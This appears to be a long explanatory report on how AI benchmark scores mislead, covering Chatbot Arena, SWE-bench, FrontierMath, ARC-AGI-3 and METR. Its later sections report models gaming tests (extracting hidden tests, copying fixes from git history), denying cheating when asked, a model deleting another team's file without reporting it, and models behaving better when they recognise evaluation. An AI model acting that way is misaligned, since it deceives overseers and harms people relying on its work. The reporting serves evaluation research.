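The operators pointed out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped, so their scores were consistent with equal quality. This doesn't address the complaint that a developer could choose the higher score.

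Chatbot Arena's operators denied favouring large companies. They said that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for, and that in 2025 they had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. They added that their policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024. But they promised that a future version would state explicitly that every developer could test multiple variants, which suggests that a small developer could have read the existing policy without realising this.

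The disagreement over open models' share of the Arena has mostly gone away. The operators objected to a figure of 8.8 per cent because it left out models like Llama, and they put the share at 40.9 per cent. Singh and colleagues' paper now gives 8.9 per cent for fully open-source models and 29.7 per cent for others with downloadable weights, a total of 38.6 per cent.

### The rules since then

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records several rule changes. In July 2025 the Arena began giving less weight to battles between models that appear often. Since September 2025, if a developer tested a model anonymously before release, the Arena has marked the model's score as "preliminary" until enough new votes come in. The operators had promised such a label only for developers that tested more than 10 models in parallel. They now publish a list of retired models and show, beside each model's rank,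 the best and worst rank it could hold within the Arena's margins of error.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated 30 April 2026, includes a rule that addresses what happened with Maverick. A developer that wants a leaderboard score before its model is generally available must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. It must also publicly promise to release the model within two weeks. If the released model differs from the tested one, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can retest it.

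Singh and colleagues' most urgent recommendation was that the Arena permanently publish every score, including those of private variants. They also recommended a public limit on private testing, for example three variants at a time. The Arena has adopted neither. *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, which appears to be its latest policy, still allows developers to test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a variant during testing, but does not allow them to stop the test of a model that is already public.

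The Arena has meanwhile become a large business. In September 2025 it began selling detailed evaluations to AI developers and other companies. Reuters reported in January 2026 that investors had valued it at $1.7 billion. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Arena's annualised revenue from evaluations had reached $100 million by June. In October it raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to UA.News (*Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*).

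Some of the new rankings don't rely on votes from visitors. Arena's *Product Changelog* lists AutoEvals, launched in July 2026, which replaces voters with programs trained on their past preferences. In October, Arena added an Alignment Index, which measures how often models take unauthorised actions, attribute things to the wrong source or falsely claim to have finished a task. Several OpenAI models led the preliminary ranking, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came sixth.

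The Arena earns money from the industry it ranks, which gives it a reason to keep private testing attractive to developers. This is a conflict of interest, but it is not evidence that paying customers get better ratings.

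## Coding benchmarks that stopped measuring coding

Chatbot Arena has no answer key, so a pleasant answer can beat a correct one. Coding benchmarks should be harder to game, because a computer can run a program and check whether it works. SWE-bench, the best known, tests whether a model can repair real software. OpenAI helped build one version and recommended another, but by July 2026 it had withdrawn its support for both.

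### How SWE-bench works

Carlos Jimenez and colleagues released SWE-bench in 2023. Its tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects whose code and history are public on GitHub. A user who finds a fault files a report, called an issue. Someone then writes a code change, called a patch, and usually adds tests that fail on the old code and pass on the new.

The model gets the issue and the whole project as it stood before the fix. It reads and edits the code, and a program then runs two sets of tests that the model hasn't seen. One set checks that the fault is gone, and the other checks that what worked before still works. The model solves the task only if its code passes every test.

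OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from SymPy, an algebra library. The function `kernS` turns text into a formula, and a user had reported that it crashed on `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The error message showed that the function had used the variable `kern` before giving it a value. A model has to find this function among SymPy's files, work out why `kern` was not set, and fix the bug. A new test checks that `kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")` returns the right formula.

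OpenAI's reviewers rated this task as fair because any correct repair would pass. But a patch that fixed this one formula and still crashed on similar ones would also pass the new test.

### The 500 tasks that OpenAI kept

OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench to track how well its models could work on their own, an ability its safety rules treated as a possible danger. It found that the benchmark underestimated the models because some tasks were nearly impossible. In one task, users of the library scikit-learn had reported that a function ignored one of its settings. The hidden test required the function to display a warning in the exact words that the project's developers had agreed on later, in a discussion the model couldn't read.

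OpenAI hired 93 software developers to review 1,699 tasks, with three reviewing each, and dropped the 68.3 per cent in which at least one reviewer found a serious fault. It published 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. Its model GPT-4o scored 33.2 per cent on them, compared with 16 per cent on the original benchmark. The new set had fewer long tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected when impossible tasks are removed. OpenAI warned at the time that models trained on internet text had probably seen some of the material.

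Verified scores became standard in launch announcements. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reviewed the benchmark for the research organisation Epoch AI. About 90 per cent of the tasks would take an experienced engineer less than an hour, and nearly half came from a single project, the web framework Django. Brand and Denain estimated that 5 to 10 per cent of the tasks were faulty, but thought a near-perfect score would still be strong evidence that a model could fix small and medium-sized bugs in Python projects.

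### The audit of February 2026

In the six months before February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit to find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark. The audit covered 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the audited tasks.

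In 35.5 per cent of the audited tasks, the tests were too strict. The tests for one task, from a program that checks Python code, load a function named `get_annotation`. That name doesn't appear in the issue, so a working solution that uses a different name fails immediately. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests covered work that wasn't in the task description. For example, a SymPy patch had fixed three faults and the tests checked all three, but the task described only one. A further 5.1 per cent had other problems.

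The 59.4 per cent figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model had trouble with. It represents 82 tasks, or 16.4 per cent of the 500, which is already well above Brand and Denain's estimate. If all 82 were impossible, no model could score more than 83.6 per cent without knowing something it shouldn't. Yet Tech Jack Solutions, a technology site, lists a score of 95 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, taken from the independent leaderboard vals.ai. If that run used all 500 tasks, the model failed 25 and must have solved at least 57 of the 82.

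A model could pass some of the faulty tasks legitimately. OpenAI called them "extremely difficult or impossible", so some may have been solvable, and a better model may be better at guessing what a project's developers would call a function. The benchmark's maintainers have also repaired some tasks over the years. But a model could also pass an unfair test by remembering the official fix.

### What the models remembered

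OpenAI first suspected its own model of relying on memory after GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of these, the tests required a new setting called `edit_only`, which the issue did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added such a setting around version 4.1, so the model included it. A programmer who knew Django well might have remembered this too, but that kind of memory would not help with a bug that nobody has fixed yet.

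For a broader check, OpenAI used GPT-5 to test GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview on what they could recall about every task in Verified. GPT-5 had the issue, the official fix and the tests, and it had 15 turns to elicit details from the other model. Another model graded how much each answer revealed, and the strongest cases were then checked for details that GPT-5 had itself revealed. All three models reproduced specifics of at least some tasks.

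The published examples aren't equally convincing. Gemini received a task's ID and reproduced most of the issue's wording and the fix, down to the line numbers, which is strong evidence that it had seen them before. Claude quoted four lines of code and the comment above them, but those lines were from the old version of the project and were deleted by the official fix. This shows that Claude had seen the project's code, which a model taking the test can read anyway. It is much weaker evidence that Claude remembered the fix.

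OpenAI did not report how many tasks each model remembered or how much this raised its score. Anthropic tried to measure the effect on its own model's score. According to *SWE-bench*, an unofficial summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had a version of Claude estimate the probability that each patch came from memory. Claude looked for copied code and distinctive comments, and ignored similarities that any competent solution would share. Anthropic then removed the suspicious tasks from every model's score and concluded that memorisation did not explain the new model's improvement.

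This is a sensible check, and removing a task for all models when only one looks suspicious makes it stricter. But Anthropic had an interest in the result, and the check can only detect memorization that shows in the text of the patch. A model that had memorized only that the tests required `edit_only`, and wrote the rest itself, could easily go undetected.

### Passing patches that don't work

OpenAI's audit of Verified was likely to miss overly lenient tests because it selected tasks with many failures, and lenient tests tend to produce passes. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) examined the passes. They added tests for parts of the code the existing tests never reached. They also generated patches that looked plausible but were wrong, and wrote tests to catch them.

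The stronger tests rejected 19.78 per cent of the previously passing patches from the 30 leading agents (models together with their harnesses). The top agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 per cent, and it dropped to fifth place. Stricter tests can also be wrong, if they require details found only in the official fix. Yu and colleagues judge the rejected patches to be incorrect, but their added tests are open to the same dispute over what counts as a fair test.

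For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, asked four maintainers of three of the projects to review 296 patches written by AI models. ("PRs" are pull requests, the form in which programmers submit patches.) The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each patch. The projects had accepted all 47 fixes at the time, but the reviewers approved only 68 per cent of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a model with 34 per cent of its patches approved scores 50 per cent.

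Even after this correction, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. On average, models scored 24 points lower when maintainers judged their patches than when automatic tests did. Some rejected patches failed to fix the bug or broke other code, but others were only badly written or ignored the project's conventions. A human programmer would normally get comments and try again, but the models had one attempt, so METR doesn't claim that they were incapable of acceptable work. The result is better evidence against reading a score of 60 per cent as "resolves 60 per cent of issues" than evidence of cheating.

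The study also found that later models improved by the maintainers' judgement as well as on the tests. The improvement was about 9.6 points a year slower by the maintainers' judgement than on the tests, but METR calls this weak evidence. Among models that were the best available at release, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is compatible with no difference.

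### The successor

Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models, had released a harder benchmark in September 2025. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng and Da, 2025) describes 1,865 tasks from 41 projects. Many of the tasks would take a professional hours or days. Deng and Da call the benchmark "contamination-resistant", and part of it uses code that isn't public. Most developers report scores on the 731 public tasks.

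In February 2026 OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. When it tried its questioning method on Pro, it found fewer and milder signs that models had memorized the tasks, and no model reproduced a complete fix. The next day *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported an audit of 100 random tasks, done with Claude's help. It found that many of the tests barely checked the required behaviour. One task was to let people join a discussion forum with an invitation and no email address, but every test supplied an email address. For another task, the tests came from a version of the software in which "is not one of" mistakenly meant the same as "is one of", so a correct program would fail.

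OpenAI reached a similar view five months later in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which reports that the best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decision, classing 200 tasks (27.4 per cent of the public set) as broken. Five engineers reviewed the same tasks separately and put the number at 249 (34.1 per cent). OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent were broken and retracted its recommendation.

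Some tests were too strict, some instructions omitted what the tests required, and other instructions were misleading. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task that asked for one space where the test expected two. For 9.4 per cent of the public tasks, the engineers most often identified the fault as tests that let incomplete work pass.

The record score of 80.3 per cent must include passes on tasks that the engineers called broken. A model with that score fails 144 of the 731 tasks, so even if all 144 were among the 249 broken ones, it still passed 105 broken tasks. Going by the engineers' main complaint about each task, lenient tests could account for at most 69 of those passes. At least 36 passes, about 5 per cent of the public set, were therefore on tasks whose main fault should have made them harder. The model might have guessed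 the missing requirements in some of these, but it might also have known them.

Models could also find answers during the test. Git, the program that stores a project's code, keeps a history of changes, and some test set-ups left the official fix in that history. Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, dropped Pro in June 2026 because some models had copied solutions from the history, a form of reward hacking. Testers can prevent this. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a new model, mentions altering Pro's official set-up to do so, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that Epoch deletes all history after the date of the issue.

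Part of the rise may have come from the harness. According to Tech Jack Solutions, the 80.3 per cent belongs to Claude Fable 5 running in Anthropic's own harness. Morph's *SWE-bench Pro* reports that in September 2026 the top score in Scale's standard harness was 61.5 per cent, while the highest score claimed by a developer was 89.9 per cent. Those scores come from different models, so the harness can't explain the whole gap. Outsiders can also reproduce some developers' figures. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, reports in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it matched OpenAI's published result for GPT-5.4 when it used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex.

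### An auditor with models in the race

OpenAI competes on the benchmarks it audited. The Decoder's article on the February audit, *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark*, pointed out that a contaminated benchmark can make rivals look better, especially makers of open models. By July OpenAI had a more specific reason to dislike Pro. In Artificial Analysis's tests, Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 31 points on Pro and between 64 and 84 on other coding tests. When Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with Datacurve's DeepSWE benchmark, Codex rose from 65 to 76 points in the combined index, overtaking one of Anthropic's models and coming within a point of another.

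That is a reason to check the audit, and other people's findings mostly support it. The LessWrong post came months earlier, and Artificial Analysis had also acted before OpenAI did. Noqta's *AI Coding Benchmarks Are Broken. Here's What to Measure* (2026) reports that Datacurve found in May that about a third of trials on Pro got the wrong grade, though Datacurve was launching a competing benchmark at the time. The February audit also used OpenAI's own GPT-5.2 as an example of contamination, and in the July audit OpenAI had to admit that it had given bad advice.

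The competition could still have affected which benchmarks OpenAI audited and when. OpenAI reviewed Pro's tasks closely only after recommending the benchmark. Readers would learn more if someone audited every popular benchmark on a schedule, regardless of which developer was leading.

### Leaked answers, practice and bad marking

A high score can mislead because the model has seen the answers, because its developer trained it for that kind of benchmark, or because the benchmark's tests accept wrong answers. Each of these problems needs a different check, though people often call them all contamination.

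The classic check for leaked answers is to test models on new problems like the old ones. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI did this for GSM8K, a widely used set of arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren. They had people write about a thousand new problems of matching difficulty, called GSM1k, and tested many models on them. Some scored up to 8 per cent lower on the new problems in the study's final version, and models that could more easily reproduce the old problems tended to drop further. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop.

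A new set of questions in the same format can't reveal whether a model was trained for that format, because such training helps equally on the old and new questions. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024), Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt gave every model the same extra training on the type of task before testing it. Newer models had previously beaten older ones trained with as much computing power, but the extra training removed most of that advantage on both GSM8K and the multiple-choice test MMLU. Much of the advantage had apparently come from the newer models already having had more training of that kind.

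Developers can also train models for SWE-bench, since GitHub has many similar issues and fixes. Branford and Kraft report a suspicion that developers choose training examples that closely resemble its tasks, with an effect much like memorisation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, recommends such training on the grounds that it teaches a model to explore a large project and plan its work. Both can be true, because practice on thousands of Python bugs probably makes a model better at fixing Python bugs, but the score then becomes a less reliable guide to how it will do on a company's private code in another language.

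A new benchmark will have the same grading faults as the old one if its makers use the same method. SWE-bench Pro had new projects and longer tasks, but its tests, like those in SWE-bench Verified, came from patches that programmers had written for each other. Such tests check one particular change and often assume details that the programmers had settled in conversation. To find these faults, someone has to read the patches, as METR's maintainers did, or probe the tests for weaknesses, as Yu and colleagues did.

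### How much of the rise is inflation

Faulty tests can't explain a rise in scores by themselves, because the same faults were there when scores were low. Overly strict tests lower scores, and lenient ones raise them for good and bad models alike, though perhaps not equally. For a score to rise, the model's ability, its knowledge of the answers, its practice on the format, or the harness has to change. When Epoch AI upgraded its harness for Verified in February 2026 and retested key models, their scores improved significantly.

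Nobody has divided the 57-point rise on Pro among these causes. The studies of Verified suggest that scores were roughly 15 to 25 points too high, depending on whether "solved" means that the code works or that a maintainer would accept it. Maintainers also approved more patches from later models, so the studies don't suggest that the improvement over time was mostly imaginary. However, the newest model METR studied was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so this evidence doesn't cover the scores above 80 per cent, where knowledge of the hidden requirements would help most.

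Older evidence suggests that a heavily used test can still rank models correctly. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers had competed on for years. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on the new photographs, but the order of the models hardly changed, and those that had gained most on the old test also gained on the new one. The researchers attributed the drop to slightly harder photographs rather than to years of tuning to the old test.

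The coding results are less reassuring, since the leading agent fell to fifth place under Yu and colleagues' stricter tests. Leaders only a few points apart can easily change places, so the drop doesn't mean the whole ranking was wrong. But the ImageNet models trained on a separate set of photographs, whereas a coding model's training data may contain the test itself, and one developer may have filtered it out more carefully than another.

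### What a developer can do about it

Developers decide how far to train a model for a test format, and outsiders can rarely tell how far they went. Developers have less control over leaks. Verified's issues and fixes are on public websites, where people discuss and copy them, so a developer that trains on public code has to find and remove them. Benchmark makers can help by putting the files behind a password or adding a canary string, a distinctive text that marks a document as test material, but neither protects against a discussion that paraphrases the answer.

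A developer can stop a model from reading the fix during a test by deleting the project's later history. Usually only the benchmark's owner can correct bad marking, but a developer can read a sample of its model's passing patches before announcing the score. OpenAI had unusual influence over Verified because it had helped choose the tasks, and it stopped reporting its own Verified scores when it published the audit. In July OpenAI named no replacement for Pro, but asked for new benchmarks written by experienced programmers specifically to test models, instead of more tasks collected from old patches.

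## One model, several scores: FrontierMath, ARC-AGI-3 and METR's time horizons

In July 2026 OpenAI asked for benchmarks that experts write specifically to test AI models, and FrontierMath is one of this kind. Epoch AI introduced it in November 2024 with new, unpublished problems by more than 60 leading mathematicians, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. In December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved more than 25 per cent of them, compared with 2 per cent for the next-best model. OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Epoch published its own results two days later, in which o3 scored about 10 per cent.

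### Why o3 scored 25 per cent and then 10

Neither number was false. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had said in December that the company got the higher score in "aggressive test-time compute settings", according to Candid.Technology. Test-time compute is the computing power a model uses while working on an answer, for example to reason for longer or try a problem several times. BusinessGhana reports that OpenAI's December results also included a lower score, which matched the one Epoch later measured.

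Epoch thought that OpenAI might have used a more powerful harness, more computing power, or an earlier set of 180 problems rather than the 290 that Epoch used. If the later set includes the earlier one, the change of problems can't explain the whole gap, because a quarter of 180 is 45, and 45 correct answers out of 290 would already be 15.5 per cent. Chance can't explain it either, since a score of 10 per cent on 290 problems has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9/290}$, or about 1.8 points. Most of the gap probably came from the computing power, the harness or the model itself.

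*OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"* (Gülen, 2025) reports that OpenAI said it had tuned the released o3 for speed. That is sensible for a product, but it means that customers did not get the system that had scored 25 per cent. The same was true of Meta's Maverick, though OpenAI's Chen had at least mentioned the special settings when he announced o3's score.

People deciding whether to pay for o3 needed the lower score, but forecasters of AI progress could learn more from the higher one because it showed what the technology could do when cost mattered less. By September 2026 OpenAI was reporting 98 per cent on the benchmark's hardest tier for a newer model, GPT-6 Astra.

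### OpenAI's stake in the benchmark

OpenAI had also funded FrontierMath, but the public learned this only when the company announced o3's score. An Epoch contractor then complained on the forum LessWrong that the contributing mathematicians had not been told about the funding. Fortune (2025) reported that Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and said OpenAI's contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing it earlier.

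Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 problems that form the core of the benchmark. It had access to the problems and solutions, except for 50 problems whose solutions Epoch planned to withhold. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

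Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to disclose its involvement publicly. Epoch asked before FrontierMath launched in November 2024 and got permission shortly before the o3 announcement. The contract did allow Epoch to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring their work, but many of them didn't know. Epoch accepts that it should have been more open with them.

Branford and Kraft add that OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train its model on the problems. They write that such behaviour "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". That is too strong here, because o3's results are hard to explain if it had memorised the answers. A model that had learned the solutions to most of the problems should have scored far above 10 per cent in Epoch's test and above 25 per cent in OpenAI's own.

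But OpenAI could have benefited from the FrontierMath problems without training on them, by using them to choose between training methods. Rivals could not do this. The 50 problems whose solutions were withheld offer a partial check, because a much lower score on them than on the rest would be suspicious. The check can detect only a large difference, since a score of 25 per cent on 50 problems has a standard error of about 6 percentage points.

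Readers now know about the relationship and can at least allow for it. Our World in Data, which republishes Epoch's scores, notes that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it.

### Two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games without instructions. A model receives the board as text and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying actions and observing what changes. People can solve all the games. A model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with human players.

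By July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score in large part to the official harness, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the record of a game grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

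OpenAI reran the benchmark's public games with two changes. It let Sol keep its reasoning, and it turned on compaction, which summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off the beginning. The score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and Sol produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI uses both settings in its own products.

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs ARC-AGI-3, tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses when the model came out in September. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the results on unpublished games. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning and uses compaction. "Effort" is a setting for how much the model reasons.

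| Effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard ($ thousand) | Cost, Provider Adapter ($ thousand) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 50 | 23 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 38 | 21 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 48 | 19 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 41 | 19 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 37 | 18 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 26 | 17 |

In its launch announcement, OpenAI cited the 99.9 per cent score and said that Astra had saturated the benchmark. It also quoted ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt, who called the model "a meaningful step change in frontier-model performance". ARC Prize put both scores at the top of its report, where it also said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI (artificial general intelligence). It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human.

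Both scores are the highest of six, but choosing the best run makes little difference in the Provider Adapter harness, where the average is 98.3 per cent. In the Standard harness the average is 44.7 per cent, and Astra can score 17.5 or 62.7 per cent depending on the effort setting, so readers need to know that setting as well as the model and harness.

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness because it gives every model the same minimal interface, which makes the comparison between companies fair. It also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. A model that fails to write down what it needs has a real weakness, and a harness that preserves the information for it would hide that weakness. ARC Prize also can't see the reasoning that the other harness preserves, so it has less evidence for explaining why a model succeeded.

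The case for the 99.9 per cent score is that customers use the model with these features turned on. Astra was also cheaper to run this way. On the tasks it solved in both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs used 49 per cent fewer tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) and were about 3.7 times as fast. The features contain no information about the games, so using them isn't metric gaming in the way that building a compiler around one benchmark program is. Human players, who supply the baseline, can also remember their earlier reasoning.

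The second argument seems stronger for a customer. It is less convincing for comparisons between companies, because each provider's features are different and the score no longer isolates the model. A harness can also give a model much more than memory. ARC Prize tried Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run its own programs. Astra wrote maze solvers and other tools for particular games. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

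Comparing scores from different harnesses can exaggerate the improvement between models. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many people, including The Next Web itself, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent. That comparison suggests an improvement of 92 points, but it was 55 in the Standard harness, so two-fifths of the apparent gain came from changing the harness. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now explains the two harnesses beside the scores.

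### METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

A score can also change after the test is over, when someone decides which runs to count. METR measures models by their 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time. The length is how long the task would take a skilled person, not how long the model runs, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains. METR gives a model software tasks of many lengths and fits a curve to its successes and failures:

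$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

Here $t$ is the length of the task and $\beta$ is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon $h$ is the task length at which the probability of success is one half.

In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. In some intermediate submissions, Sol included code that revealed information about a task's hidden tests. On another task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depended on what METR did with such runs:

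| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

A small change in the success rate can have such a large effect because the curve may cross 50 per cent at a task length far beyond that of most of the tasks. Suppose a model completes 80 per cent of one-hour tasks and 60 per cent of eight-hour tasks. The curve through those points gives a horizon of 19 hours. If counting cheating runs as successes raises the eight-hour figure to 70 per cent, the horizon becomes 210 hours.

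Each rule has some merit. Counting a cheating run as a failure makes sense to a user, who didn't get the work done, but it may underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with a skill the task was not meant to measure. Leaving it out looks neutral, but here it left METR with no data for several informative long tasks.

METR said that none of the three numbers was a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the lowest estimate would put Sol roughly level with Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6. Anyone who quoted only the highest could have claimed that the model completed tasks that take a person nearly seven working weeks, while a developer that wanted to show its model was not dangerously capable could have quoted only the lowest.

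METR still had to judge whether Sol could fully automate AI research, which OpenAI's safety rules treat as a critical danger. It concluded that Sol could not. Because its independent measurement had failed, METR based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had provided. METR's contract also required OpenAI to approve the post before publication. METR says that the review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

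### How models cheat on tests

Reward hacking is the usual name for what METR calls cheating. The term comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the program gives full marks whenever a set of tests passes, a model that tampers with the tests scores as high as one that repairs the code, and training strengthens the tampering. A model that has learned to do this may also exploit a benchmark's scoring.

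METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that the models showed awareness that users did not want this behaviour, and rejected cheating strategies when asked about them, so they aren't simply misunderstanding their instructions. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute, a British government body, reported on five leading models it had given cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) says that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

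Testers usually count cheating by reading the records of a model's work or having another model read them. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, points out that both methods can be unreliable and instead plants exploitable flaws in the tasks, so that a program can detect automatically when a model uses one. This makes the count more reliable for the planted flaws, but a model might recognise them as bait and still exploit others. METR believes that the harness's instructions and a task's exact wording affect how often models cheat, so a cheating rate, like a score, depends on the test's settings.

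Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety, launched its public *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 with cheating rates for 20 models. Each rate is the share of runs in which a model cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. In one run, a model that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using and then finished without reporting the deletion.

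| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

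OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest cheating rates, though Claude Opus 5 cheated more often than Gemini 4 Neon. With only 25 scenarios, the margins of error are wide. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, so the exact order of the models with the lowest rates is uncertain. The gap between those models and Gemini 3.8 Flash is far too large to be due to chance.

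A low rate can mean that a model cheats less, or that it behaves better when it recognises a test. In its system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated than GPT-6 Astra did. In June, METR said it found Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring because OpenAI had detected and reported the behaviour, and that it might worry more about a future model that showed much less of it. Gray Swan's tests can't settle which explanation is right for Astra, but keeping the test items private makes it harder for developers to train for them.

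Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* adds that Gray Swan developed 12 further tests with Nvidia, whose models it also ranks. Those ties are a reason for someone else to repeat the tests, but they don't explain why one Google model did so much worse than another.

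### When an outsider gets the same score

Independent tests often confirm the scores that developers report. Epoch AI compared published scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, with its own results. It tested eight leading models, each from a different developer, that were released between 2023 and 2025.

| Model | Published score | Epoch's score | Epoch's standard error |
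|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 |

For each of the eight models, Epoch divided the difference between the two scores by the standard error. The result for GPT-5 was $(85.7 - 84.5)/2.2 \approx 0.55$. A difference normally has to reach 1.96 to count as significant, and none of the results was above 1, not even the one for Maverick, whose Chatbot Arena score had been controversial.

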